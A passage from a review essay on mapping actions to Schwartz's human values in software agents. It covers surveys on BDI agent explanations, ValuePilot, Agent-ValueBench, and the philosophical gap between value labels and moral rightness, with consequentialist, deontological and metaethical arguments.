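| Desire | "I desired to getShopCoffee" |

The explanation changes with the agent's priorities. If quality and price matter equally and distance matters less, the program explains that the shop is better on quality and distance. The explanation leaves out that the shop is also the most expensive option, even though price is now one of the two most important attributes. A user would have to ask again to learn what the agent had sacrificed.

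Winikoff and colleagues asked 109 online workers to rank five explanations of what the agent had done. The two that did best were a valuing combined with a belief, such as "This is the best possible coffee available; I had no money", and a concrete comparison of the options, such as that the office coffee was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's. Each worker saw the agent get coffee from the kitchen, the office or the shop, and the explanation with a belief beat the concrete comparison in two of these three groups. The bare claim that this was the best possible coffee available came last, except when the agent had gone to the shop, where the claim was plainly true. For an agent with a value tree, this suggests that "I did it for universalism" would be unhelpful by itself, and that the agent should add the beliefs behind its choice or compare the options. However, none of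 the explanations in the survey was based on Schwartz's values.

Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, used a different scenario. A phone assistant buys its user a bus ticket home, although she usually walks or cycles, and she asks why. Respondents most liked the explanation that combined valuings with beliefs. The table shows how each kind of reason changed the odds that respondents would prefer an explanation containing it.

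| Kind of reason | Change in the odds |
|---|---|
| Valuing | About 11 times as high |
| Belief | About 2.3 times as high |
| Desire | About 1.7 times as high |
| Link to a later step | About 0.3 times as high |

The figure for links is the least certain because only one of the five explanations included a link, and that explanation was also the longest. Winikoff and Sidorenko therefore don't recommend dropping links yet.

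*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) extended the program to explain why an agent did one thing instead of another, by leaving out every reason that applies equally to both actions. Suppose the agent used its own staff card to get kitchen coffee. The full explanation has six reasons, including that Ann was out and that the agent preferred the kitchen to the shop. If the user asks why it didn't borrow a colleague's card, only two reasons remain, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use that one. In 1,000 randomly generated goal-plan trees, the length of the typical contrastive explanation changed little as full explanations grew beyond ten reasons.

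Winikoff then surveyed people about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. He analysed 104 of 161 responses, after removing people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. Respondents preferred contrastive explanations in two scenarios and full ones in two others, and had no clear preference in the remaining two. One contrastive explanation may have failed because it addressed the wrong alternative, explaining why the robot had not tossed the pancake when respondents may have been wondering whether the pancake was ready to flip.

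Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust for the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. The drone result has a p-value of 0.042, which would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing two systems.

Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than giving no explanation. In two scenarios, people who saw a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who saw none. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations can reduce trust.

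All three surveys measured how people respond to explanations, not whether the labels behind them were correct. If a designer had wrongly labelled the kitchen coffee as excellent, the program would have produced an equally fluent explanation, and people who hadn't tasted the coffee might have liked it just as much.

### ValuePilot and the choices of forty people

A language model can label far more actions than a designer can. In *ValuePilot*, Luo, Lam and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to write household scenarios, list ten possible actions for each, and score every action on six values, from −1 (strongly against the value) to 1 (strongly for it). The values were curiosity, energy, security, happiness, intimacy and fairness. They drew on Maslow's hierarchy of needs and earlier research on values to choose these six, and only security shares its name with one of Schwartz's ten values.

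Language models then identified the values in each scenario again without being told which values GPT-4 had started from, so that the program could discard scenarios that involved other values. Human reviewers checked the scores for consistency and removed extreme or unrealistic actions. This left 11,938 scenarios and 100,255 actions. Because the reviewers saw the existing scores, they may have accepted plausible ones even when they would have chosen different scores themselves.

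Luo and colleagues trained a small language model to predict such scores. When it rated the values in new scenarios, 66.7 per cent of its scores were within 0.2 of the reference scores, compared with 51.6 per cent for the best of four larger models. Its average error was 0.19, compared with 0.24 for the larger model. The larger models had no training on these data, so part of the small model's advantage may come from having learned how GPT-4 assigns scores.

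In the second test, forty people rated how much each of the six values mattered to them, then ranked the actions in eleven scenarios. ValuePilot had to predict the rankings from the ratings. It adjusts each action's score to the person and the scenario, compares the actions in pairs on every value, and puts the action that does best overall first.

Similarity, one of the table's two measures, is the overlap between the predicted and actual rankings, averaged over the top one, top two, top three and so on. The last row shows the results expected from guessing if each list had ten actions.

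| Method | Similarity | First choice correct |
|---|---|---|
| ValuePilot | 73.2% | 46.1% |
| ValuePilot without the scenario | 70.0% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, given the same ratings | 66.6% | 34.8% |
| ValuePilot without the person's ratings | 61.1% | 31.8% |
| Guessing | 55% | 10% |

Even guessing scores 55 per cent on similarity, so every method looks good on that measure. The most informative comparison is between ValuePilot with and without the person's ratings of their values. Including the ratings raised the share of correct first choices by 14 percentage points. This is among the better evidence that scores linking actions to values can help predict what individuals prefer. But the participants only said what they would choose in imagined scenarios, and what people say they would do often predicts their behaviour poorly.

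One step in ValuePilot's formula also works against its purpose. It gives an action a bonus when the size of its score on a value matches the importance of that value to the person, even if the score is negative. For example, the step changes a security score of −0.9 to about −0.35 for a person who rates security at 0.8, but to about −0.59 for a person who rates it at 0.2. It therefore treats the action as less harmful for the person who cares more about security. A later step offsets this error at least in part by giving security more weight for that person, but a designer who reused the formula should still take the sign of the score into account.

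### Agent-ValueBench and what language-model agents favour

Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-ValueBench*, inferred agents' values from their behaviour. Their benchmark has 4,335 tasks in 394 simulated software environments. It covers 28 lists of values, one of which contains the ten values that Schwartz's 40-portrait questionnaire measures. Each task puts two values in conflict without mentioning either, and the way the agent carries out the task shows which one it favours.

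The links between actions and values come from a language model and human psychologists:

1. The language model writes a task and two example runs, each favouring one of the values, with checkpoints that show observable differences between them.
2. It then writes scoring questions for each value. They cover what the agent pays attention to, how it interprets the evidence and what it does.
3. Psychologists check every task and set of questions, and repair or rewrite the poor ones.
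4. A language model acts as judge and answers each question about the agent's run with 0, 1 or 2, using a description of the behaviour that deserves each score.

The agent's adherence to a value is the weighted average of these answers, apparently on a scale of 0 to 10. The judge scores the two values separately, so an agent can adhere to both or neither. To rank the values, Dong and colleagues treat each task as a match that one value wins. They then give each value a strength, so that a value with strength 3 would win three out of four tasks against one with strength 1.

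This is the most thorough human check of links between actions and values among the models discussed here. The questions about attention and interpretation come closer to an agent's purpose than labeling the outward act would. There were more than 60,000 runs, too many for the psychologists to check themselves, so the results depend on the judge, which Dong and colleagues validated separately.

The fourteen language models tested had similar priorities. Average adherence to Schwartz's values was highest for security (6.93), self-direction (6.80) and universalism (6.49), and lowest for hedonism (4.96), stimulation (5.00) and benevolence (5.23). People in most countries also rate self-direction and universalism highly, but put benevolence first. The difference may partly reflect the tasks, since a software agent has no family or friends to look after. One exception among the models was Qwen3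 30B A3B, one of the smaller ones, which ranked hedonism first and universalism seventh.

These averages cannot confirm or refute the value circle, because the circle describes how priorities vary together across people. A test would have to check whether the models that favour security most also favour stimulation and self-direction least. The benchmark also pairs all values except those with overlapping meanings, so some tasks may force a conflict between values that Schwartz considers compatible.

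A language model showed different priorities when it answered multiple-choice questions than when it acted, so asking an agent what it values is a poor substitute for observing its actions.

Second, the models' priorities depended on the harness, the software that gives a language model its tools and feeds the results back to it. Conformity ranked seventh among Claude Sonnet 4.6's values in a simple harness and second in one called OpenClaw. The effect also varied by model, with OpenClaw raising Kimi K2.5's adherence to stimulation but lowering it in the other two models tested. A value profile therefore describes a model in a particular harness, and a designer who changes the harness should measure the profile again.

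Dong and colleagues also tried to impose a new order of priority on five moral values from another theory. Instructions built into the harness as a "skill" put an average of 3.7 of the five values in the intended place, compared with 1.3 for an ordinary prompt. They counted only the best of three harnesses for the skill but tested the prompt only in the simple harness, so the skill's real advantage is probably smaller.

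### Agents that start from all ten values

Two other projects with language-model agents use Schwartz's full list. In *Human Values Matter*, each resident of a simulated community receives an instruction such as "You prioritize Benevolence", along with its current state, recent memories and observations. The language model then chooses what the resident does. The model links benevolence to actions such as sharing food while choosing, so nobody has to define the link beforehand. However, the link is not recorded, so people cannot inspect it.

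*Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations* makes the link explicit by scoring how well each action satisfies each value. The program combines these scores with the agent's ten weights, which add up to 1, and with a penalty factor γ between 0 and 1, which lowers the score of actions such as greedy ones:

score = γ × (sum of weight × satisfaction over the ten values).

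The penalty can change which action an agent chooses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent gives power a weight of 0.5 and universalism 0.3. Hoarding resources satisfies power by 0.9 and universalism by 0, so it scores 0.45 before any penalty. Sharing satisfies power by 0.1 and universalism by 0.9, so it scores 0.32. The agent would hoard. If greed carries a γ of 0.5, hoarding falls to about 0.23 and the agent shares instead. It shares because of the designer's view of greed, even though it still gives power more weight, so a researcher who saw only the sharing might wrongly conclude that the agent cared more about universalism.

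Satisfaction can't be negative in this formula, so the penalty is the only way hoarding loses points for setting back universalism. The program also adds a score for following social norms, and subtracts points for suspected deception and for a measure of the agent's contribution to the group. An agent's behaviour therefore doesn't directly reflect its ten weights.

The simulation starts with nine actions: four selfish ones (such as declaring war), four cooperative ones (such as proposing peace), and waiting idly. If the language model suggests another action, the program adds it to the options. Each new action needs ten satisfaction scores, and assigning them is the labelling problem that automatic mapping is meant to solve. The paper calls it very important to validate agents' actions through experiments with people.

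### Which models test their links

The table separates evidence about the links from evidence about other parts of each model.

| Model | Values | Source of the links | Evidence about the links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking ban and coronavirus simulations | Values combined with norms or needs | Modellers | Assumed |
| Ultimatum game (Mercuur and colleagues) | Wealth and fairness | Modellers | Indirect, from a comparison with human play |
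| Coffee agent (Winikoff and colleagues) | Quality, cost and distance | Designers | Assumed; the surveys tested the explanations |
| ValuePilot (Luo and colleagues) | Six of its own | GPT-4 | Human review, and the rankings of 40 people |
| Agent-ValueBench (Dong and colleagues) | 28 lists, including Schwartz's ten | A language model and psychologists | Psychologists checked every task and set of questions |
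| *Human Values Matter* | Schwartz's ten | A language model, while the simulation runs | Left implicit in the language model's choices |

The fishing village is one of the models in which researchers assumed the links between actions and values. For the voting agents, the links come from a program that detects values in text, which researchers have tested on labelled sentences but not on voters' own reasons.

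Even in the two projects with human reviewers, the reviewers checked actions that a language model had written. A reviewer can judge that sharing food fits benevolence, but an invented character has no real motive to check that judgment against. A stricter test would be to record what real people did and why, have a program label descriptions of the actions alone, and compare its labels with the people's stated reasons.

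## What the mapping says about right and wrong

Suppose a captain in the fishing village makes a deckhand stand outside through a freezing night so that the crew will fear him. His purpose falls under "authority", which belongs to power. Suppose also that, after a series of thefts, the village council jails a man it knows to be innocent so that people will feel safe again. Its purpose falls under "social order", which belongs to security. A program could label both acts correctly, but the labels would not show that the captain's act is cruel and the council's is unjust.

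The mapping can seem to justify such acts because three different statements about them are easy to confuse:

- Jailing the man serves security. A designer can check this against the council's purpose and the effects of its decision.
- People value security. Researchers can check this with questionnaires.
- Jailing the man is right. This needs a moral argument.

Schwartz's theory supports at most the first two. When Schwartz (2022) treats values as standards for judging actions, he is describing how people judge, and the councillors may judge this way and still reach a terrible decision. In Sanderson's (2017) interview with him, *‘I’ve built a good mousetrap and people come to use it’*, Schwartz calls his orientation "pure science". He also expresses a moral view that his theory doesn't imply, which is that people who try to change others' values should be open about it and leave them free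 to resist.

A tree that also records the values an act demotes gives more information, but it still doesn't show whether the act is right or wrong. The captain's act demotes benevolence, and a donation to promote equality may demote power. Most people see a moral objection to the captain's act but not to the donation, because they already have a view about which values matter morally.

*Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* notes that self-transcendence may relate to ethical choices more directly than self-enhancement does. Even so, a designer who treats universalism and benevolence as the moral values and the rest as matters of taste could misjudge some actions. An official who gives his unqualified nephew a job out of loyalty serves benevolence but treats the other applicants unfairly, while somebody who becomes mayor out of ambition serves power and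 may wrong nobody.

### The step from "is" to "ought"

David Hume complained in the eighteenth century that writers on morality move from what is to what ought to be without explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* gives several readings of the passage. On the dominant twentieth-century reading, purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. For example, the argument "The decision serves security, and nearly everybody values security, so the decision is right" fails because neither premise connects serving a value with being right.

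Other interpreters think Hume meant only that people first discover right and wrong through feelings of approval and disapproval. On this reading, people who have these concepts can then draw moral conclusions from facts. Even then, someone who concludes that the council acted wrongly relies on an existing disapproval of punishing the innocent, and the action's link to security gives no further support for that conclusion.

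The argument becomes valid if we add the premise that an act is right whenever it serves a value people hold. But then the captain and the council both acted rightly. If "right" means "required", the premise is also contradictory, because it requires both jailing the man, which serves security, and releasing him, which serves universalism. If "right" means "permitted", the premise permits nearly every deliberate act, since nearly all of them serve one of the ten values.

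Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, reject the similar premise that machines ought to reflect observed human values. They point out that most people cheat a little and that whole societies have condoned slavery. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) adds that the premise is self-defeating, because people don't want to have all the values they observe in others.

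Removing the bad examples doesn't avoid the problem. Kim and colleagues discuss the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. Its designers left out race and ethnicity, so the results miss a widespread prejudice and don't fully describe people's values. Nobody has examined the remaining preferences ethically either. Similarly, if a designer deleted power from a value tree to prevent cruelty, the tree would no longer describe what people value, and the deletion would need a moral reason.

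Asking people what one *should* value doesn't help determine right and wrong either. *What Kinds of Value Motives* did something close to this, using a modified version of Schwartz's survey with 1,456 people in eight countries to measure both personal values and "prescriptive" ones, meaning what society expects people to value. Those expectations are also facts about a society, and a society can expect people to value the wrong things.

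### Four ways to add a moral principle

#### Deferring to the person's own priorities

In the formal model from *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, an agent's own standards determine which actions it may take. The agent sets a threshold for each value and gives each possible outcome a weight on each value. An outcome is acceptable if its weight on every value is at or above the threshold for that value. The agent may only take actions whose new outcomes are all acceptable.

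Suppose the captain sets a threshold of 3 for authority and 1 for kindness. He gives the outcome "the deckhand obeys out of fear" a weight of 4 on authority and 1 on kindness, so it passes. It would fail if his threshold for kindness were 3. The paper calls outcomes that fail "immoral", in quotation marks, and says it isn't proposing a moral machine.

The best argument for deferring to a person's own values is that people are entitled to run their own lives. If a woman cares more about pleasure than health, her meal robot should probably serve the cake. Thresholds are also less demanding than a duty always to do the best one can, which is why some philosophers defend "good enough" as a moral standard.

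However, the captain's act mainly affects somebody else. Under this rule, the less he cares about kindness, the fewer of his acts count as wrong. An outcome also passes automatically on any value he has never assessed it on, so the rule permits him more when he is thoughtless too. Pettit (2024) argues in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited* that settling for "good enough" is irrational when doing better is just as easy. If the captain could keep order equally well by talking to the crew, a low threshold for kindness would still let him choose the freezing night.

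*The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that a choice may express only a whim or a misunderstanding. A program that infers a person's priorities from their choices may therefore give weight to something the person would disown.

#### Giving weight to widely shared priorities

A designer could instead rank the values by the order of importance that most societies share, with benevolence at the top and power at the bottom. That ranking would count heavily against the captain. Schwartz and Bardi (2001) note in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* that pursuing power often involves harming or exploiting others.

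This rule is attractive because no single person or designer decides what matters. People with very different religions and governments could recognise the ranking as roughly their own.

But the ranking is less helpful in the council's case. Security comes in the middle, below universalism, so the verdict depends on how much of each value is at stake. The ranking also favours insiders. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that universalism ranks below benevolence partly because people need it mainly when dealing with outsiders, and that it might threaten a group's solidarity during a conflict. A council that followed the ranking could be generous to its own villagers and harsh to a stranger. Favouring insiders may explain why groups hold together, but it doesn't show that the stranger matters less.

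#### Promoting the values as much as possible

Consequentialists hold that whether an act is right depends on its consequences. Pettit defends a version in which an act is right if it promotes the good better than the alternatives do, and the good must be neutral, meaning it doesn't depend on who is acting. Value trees seem well suited to this view because they already record what an action promotes and demotes.

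Most of the agents described earlier calculate only what an action does for their own values, so they are not consequentialists in this sense. A consequentialist captain would have to count the deckhand's losses too. To use invented numbers, if the freezing night gives the captain 20 points of power and takes 60 points of security from the deckhand, the act is wrong because the loss is larger than the gain. The strongest argument for this approach is that it counts everybody affected and explains why some harms are worth causing, as when a doctor gives a painful injection.

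The main objection to judging actions by their total score is that it seems to allow harming anyone if others gain enough. Cummiskey (2020) explains in *Consequentialism* that if the right act is whatever promotes the good, no action is ruled out in principle. For example, if jailing an innocent man gives 300 villagers 1 point of security each and takes 200 points from him, jailing him produces a net gain of 100 points.

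Schwartz's ten values are also a problematic measure of the good because they describe what motivates people, not what is worth having. Suppose forty crew members enjoy watching the deckhand suffer, and each gains 2 points of hedonism. The total now favours cruelty by 40. A consequentialist can refuse to count pleasure in cruelty as good, but the value tree gives no reason to refuse. Kim and colleagues make the related point that a number for how much people want something is not the "utility" of classical utilitarians, who meant something good in itself, such as happiness.

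Adding up the points also involves the moral assumption that enough wealth can make up for any loss of fairness. *The Specification Trap* calls the idea that human values take the form of a utility function a normative commitment presented as a modelling choice. Consequentialists needn't accept the idea, though. Pettit allows that two options may be good in such different ways that no single scale can rank them.

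Rule consequentialists have a better answer about the innocent man. They judge an act by the rule it falls under, and a rule by what would happen if people generally accepted it. If councils could jail innocent people whenever it seemed useful, they would often be wrong, and everyone would have reason to fear them. The answer is plausible, but an ordinary mapping can't apply it, because its labels give the effects of single acts rather than the effects of a whole society accepting a rule.

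#### Adding duties and rights as constraints

A designer can also set limits that hold no matter how much value an action would promote, such as "do not punish anyone you know to be innocent". The agent removes the forbidden actions and then uses the value tree to choose among the rest. The council could increase patrols or put locks on the boats, but it could not jail the man.

Kim and colleagues show how such principles could be combined with facts about people. The conditions an act must meet to be right come from ethics, and researchers use observation to check whether the act meets them. For example, if a principle forbids interfering with people's plans without their consent, researchers still have to find out what people plan and what they have agreed to. A mapping could help answer such questions without having to justify the principle.

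Constraints fit the conviction that the man's innocence is reason enough not to jail him, however frightened the villagers are. But it is hard to explain why a person who hates injustice should not commit one to prevent several. Suppose a mob will hang three innocent people unless the council jails one innocent man. The constraint still forbids jailing him, and many people would find this hard to accept.

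Somebody also has to choose the constraints. Kim and colleagues discuss a program that learned principles from the intuitions of professional ethicists, and object that experts notoriously disagree. They instead derive principles from the logic of action, so that the justification doesn't depend on a survey, but philosophers disagree about those derivations too.

### What the ten values leave out

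In *Deontological ethics* (2011), McNaughton and Rawling write that common-sense morality recognises special obligations, constraints and permissions. Schwartz's list includes some related values. Benevolence, for example, includes loyalty to friends, and many people think that friends have special obligations to each other. But promises, desert and rights are not among the specific values on his survey. The table shows the values closest to them, based on the survey items discussed earlier and Common Cause Foundation's *Values Map* (2023), which redraws Schwartz's circle.

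| Moral idea | Nearest specific values | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Promises | Honest, responsible, loyal (benevolence) | The claim of the particular person who received the promise |
| Desert | Social justice (universalism), reciprocation of favours (security) | What somebody has earned or done to deserve reward or punishment |
| Rights | Freedom (self-direction), equality (universalism) | A limit on what others may do to a person, even for a good end |

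Schwartz's theory can describe someone's motive for keeping a promise, whether benevolence or conformity, but it doesn't cover whether she owes it to anyone to keep it. This isn't a flaw, because it is a theory of motivation.

Even with the missing ideas added to the tree, for instance "keep promises" under benevolence, an agent that promotes promise-keeping would have to break its own promise whenever this led two other people to keep theirs. The philosopher W. D. Ross thought that a promise binds the person who made it, even when breaking it would do slightly more good.

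The article on consequentialism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this problem further with a series of cases. A doctor can save five dying patients by killing one healthy person and transplanting his organs:

1. If the only value is life, the doctor should kill him, because five lives are worth more than one.
2. Consequentialists can avoid this by counting a killing as worse than other deaths. But suppose the five are dying because other people tried to murder them. If they die, there will be five killings instead of one, so the doctor should again operate.
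3. They can then let the doctor give extra weight to killings that *she* commits. But suppose she wounded the five herself. By operating she commits one killing instead of five.

Most people still think the operation is wrong in the second case, though the article grants that intuitions about the third are less clear. The article concludes that adding rights, fairness or desert to the list of values cannot solve the third case, because each option violates somebody's right not to be killed. To forbid the operation there, a consequentialist needs a different way of getting from values to right action, such as judging rules instead of acts.

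Pettit describes this as the difference between promoting a value and honouring it. Someone who promotes respect tries to increase respect overall, while someone who honours it treats people with respect herself. A link marked "promotes" in a value tree can't express honouring.

The purpose of an act may matter here too. Pettit thinks a consequentialist should count what people give each other by acting from a certain attitude, such as the respect one person gives another by acting respectfully. If he is right, it is worse for the captain to order a deckhand to stay outside to humiliate him than to give the same order because the boat needs a lookout, even if the deckhand gets equally cold. A mapping that records purposes could then be evidence of whether an act is right. On a common view, which Pettit rejects, attitudes affect how much we blame the captain but not whether his act was wrong.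 On either view, the program would also have to count the harm the captain foresaw, as in the case of Hal and the insulin.

Osman and d'Inverno's work with doctors in Barcelona fills some of the gaps with the four principles of medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. The doctors already treat these as standards for good conduct, but they still need a way to decide when two of them conflict, as when a patient refuses a treatment that would save her life.

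### What agreement on values could mean

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin used "universal values" for values that most people, in most places and times, actually hold. The economist Amartya Sen uses the term for values that all people have reason to hold, even if some don't hold them. Schwartz's surveys are direct evidence about universal values in Berlin's sense. Whether they are also evidence about universal values in Sen's sense depends on what makes moral claims true.

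Moral realists, who believe that some acts are right or wrong whatever anybody thinks, could treat agreement between societies as evidence of moral truth only if that truth best explains the agreement. Schwartz and Bardi tentatively suggest that societies rank values similarly because the ranking helps groups function. If so, we would expect much the same ranking whether or not it was morally correct. A realist can reply that helping people live together is part of what makes kindness good. That may well be true, but it is a separate moral claim that the surveys don't establish.

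Relativists believe that an act is right or wrong only relative to the standards of a society or person. For them, agreement shows that many moral codes overlap. In Schwartz and Bardi's samples from black African populations and Fiji, however, people ranked conformity first, which the researchers suggest may reflect life in large, interdependent households. A relativist can say that neither this ranking nor one that puts another value first is mistaken. The problem with this view is that it implies a society that accepts slavery is not mistaken by its own standards, while a reformer who opposes slavery is.

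Constructivists believe that moral truths depend on what people would accept under suitable conditions, for example if they were informed and impartial. Hume based morality on feeling, but he described a similar condition. On his account, to judge the captain we have to take up a "common point of view" by sympathising with each person who deals with him, including the deckhand. On this view, surveys can help us understand what the deckhand cares about, but they can't replace the exercise, because respondents report the priorities they already have, including ones that depend on ignorance or self-interest. The weakness of this approach is that choosing the conditions, including whose viewpoint counts, is already a moral decision.

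Surveys may also overstate how much people agree. *Universalism values and the inclusiveness of our moral universe* (2007) used national samples from 21 countries to study whom people think universalism covers. The findings suggest that in societies with high "moral inclusiveness", people understand it as applying to all members of society. In a less inclusive village, the councillors could rate equality and social justice as highly as anyone else and still see no conflict between those values and jailing an innocent foreigner.
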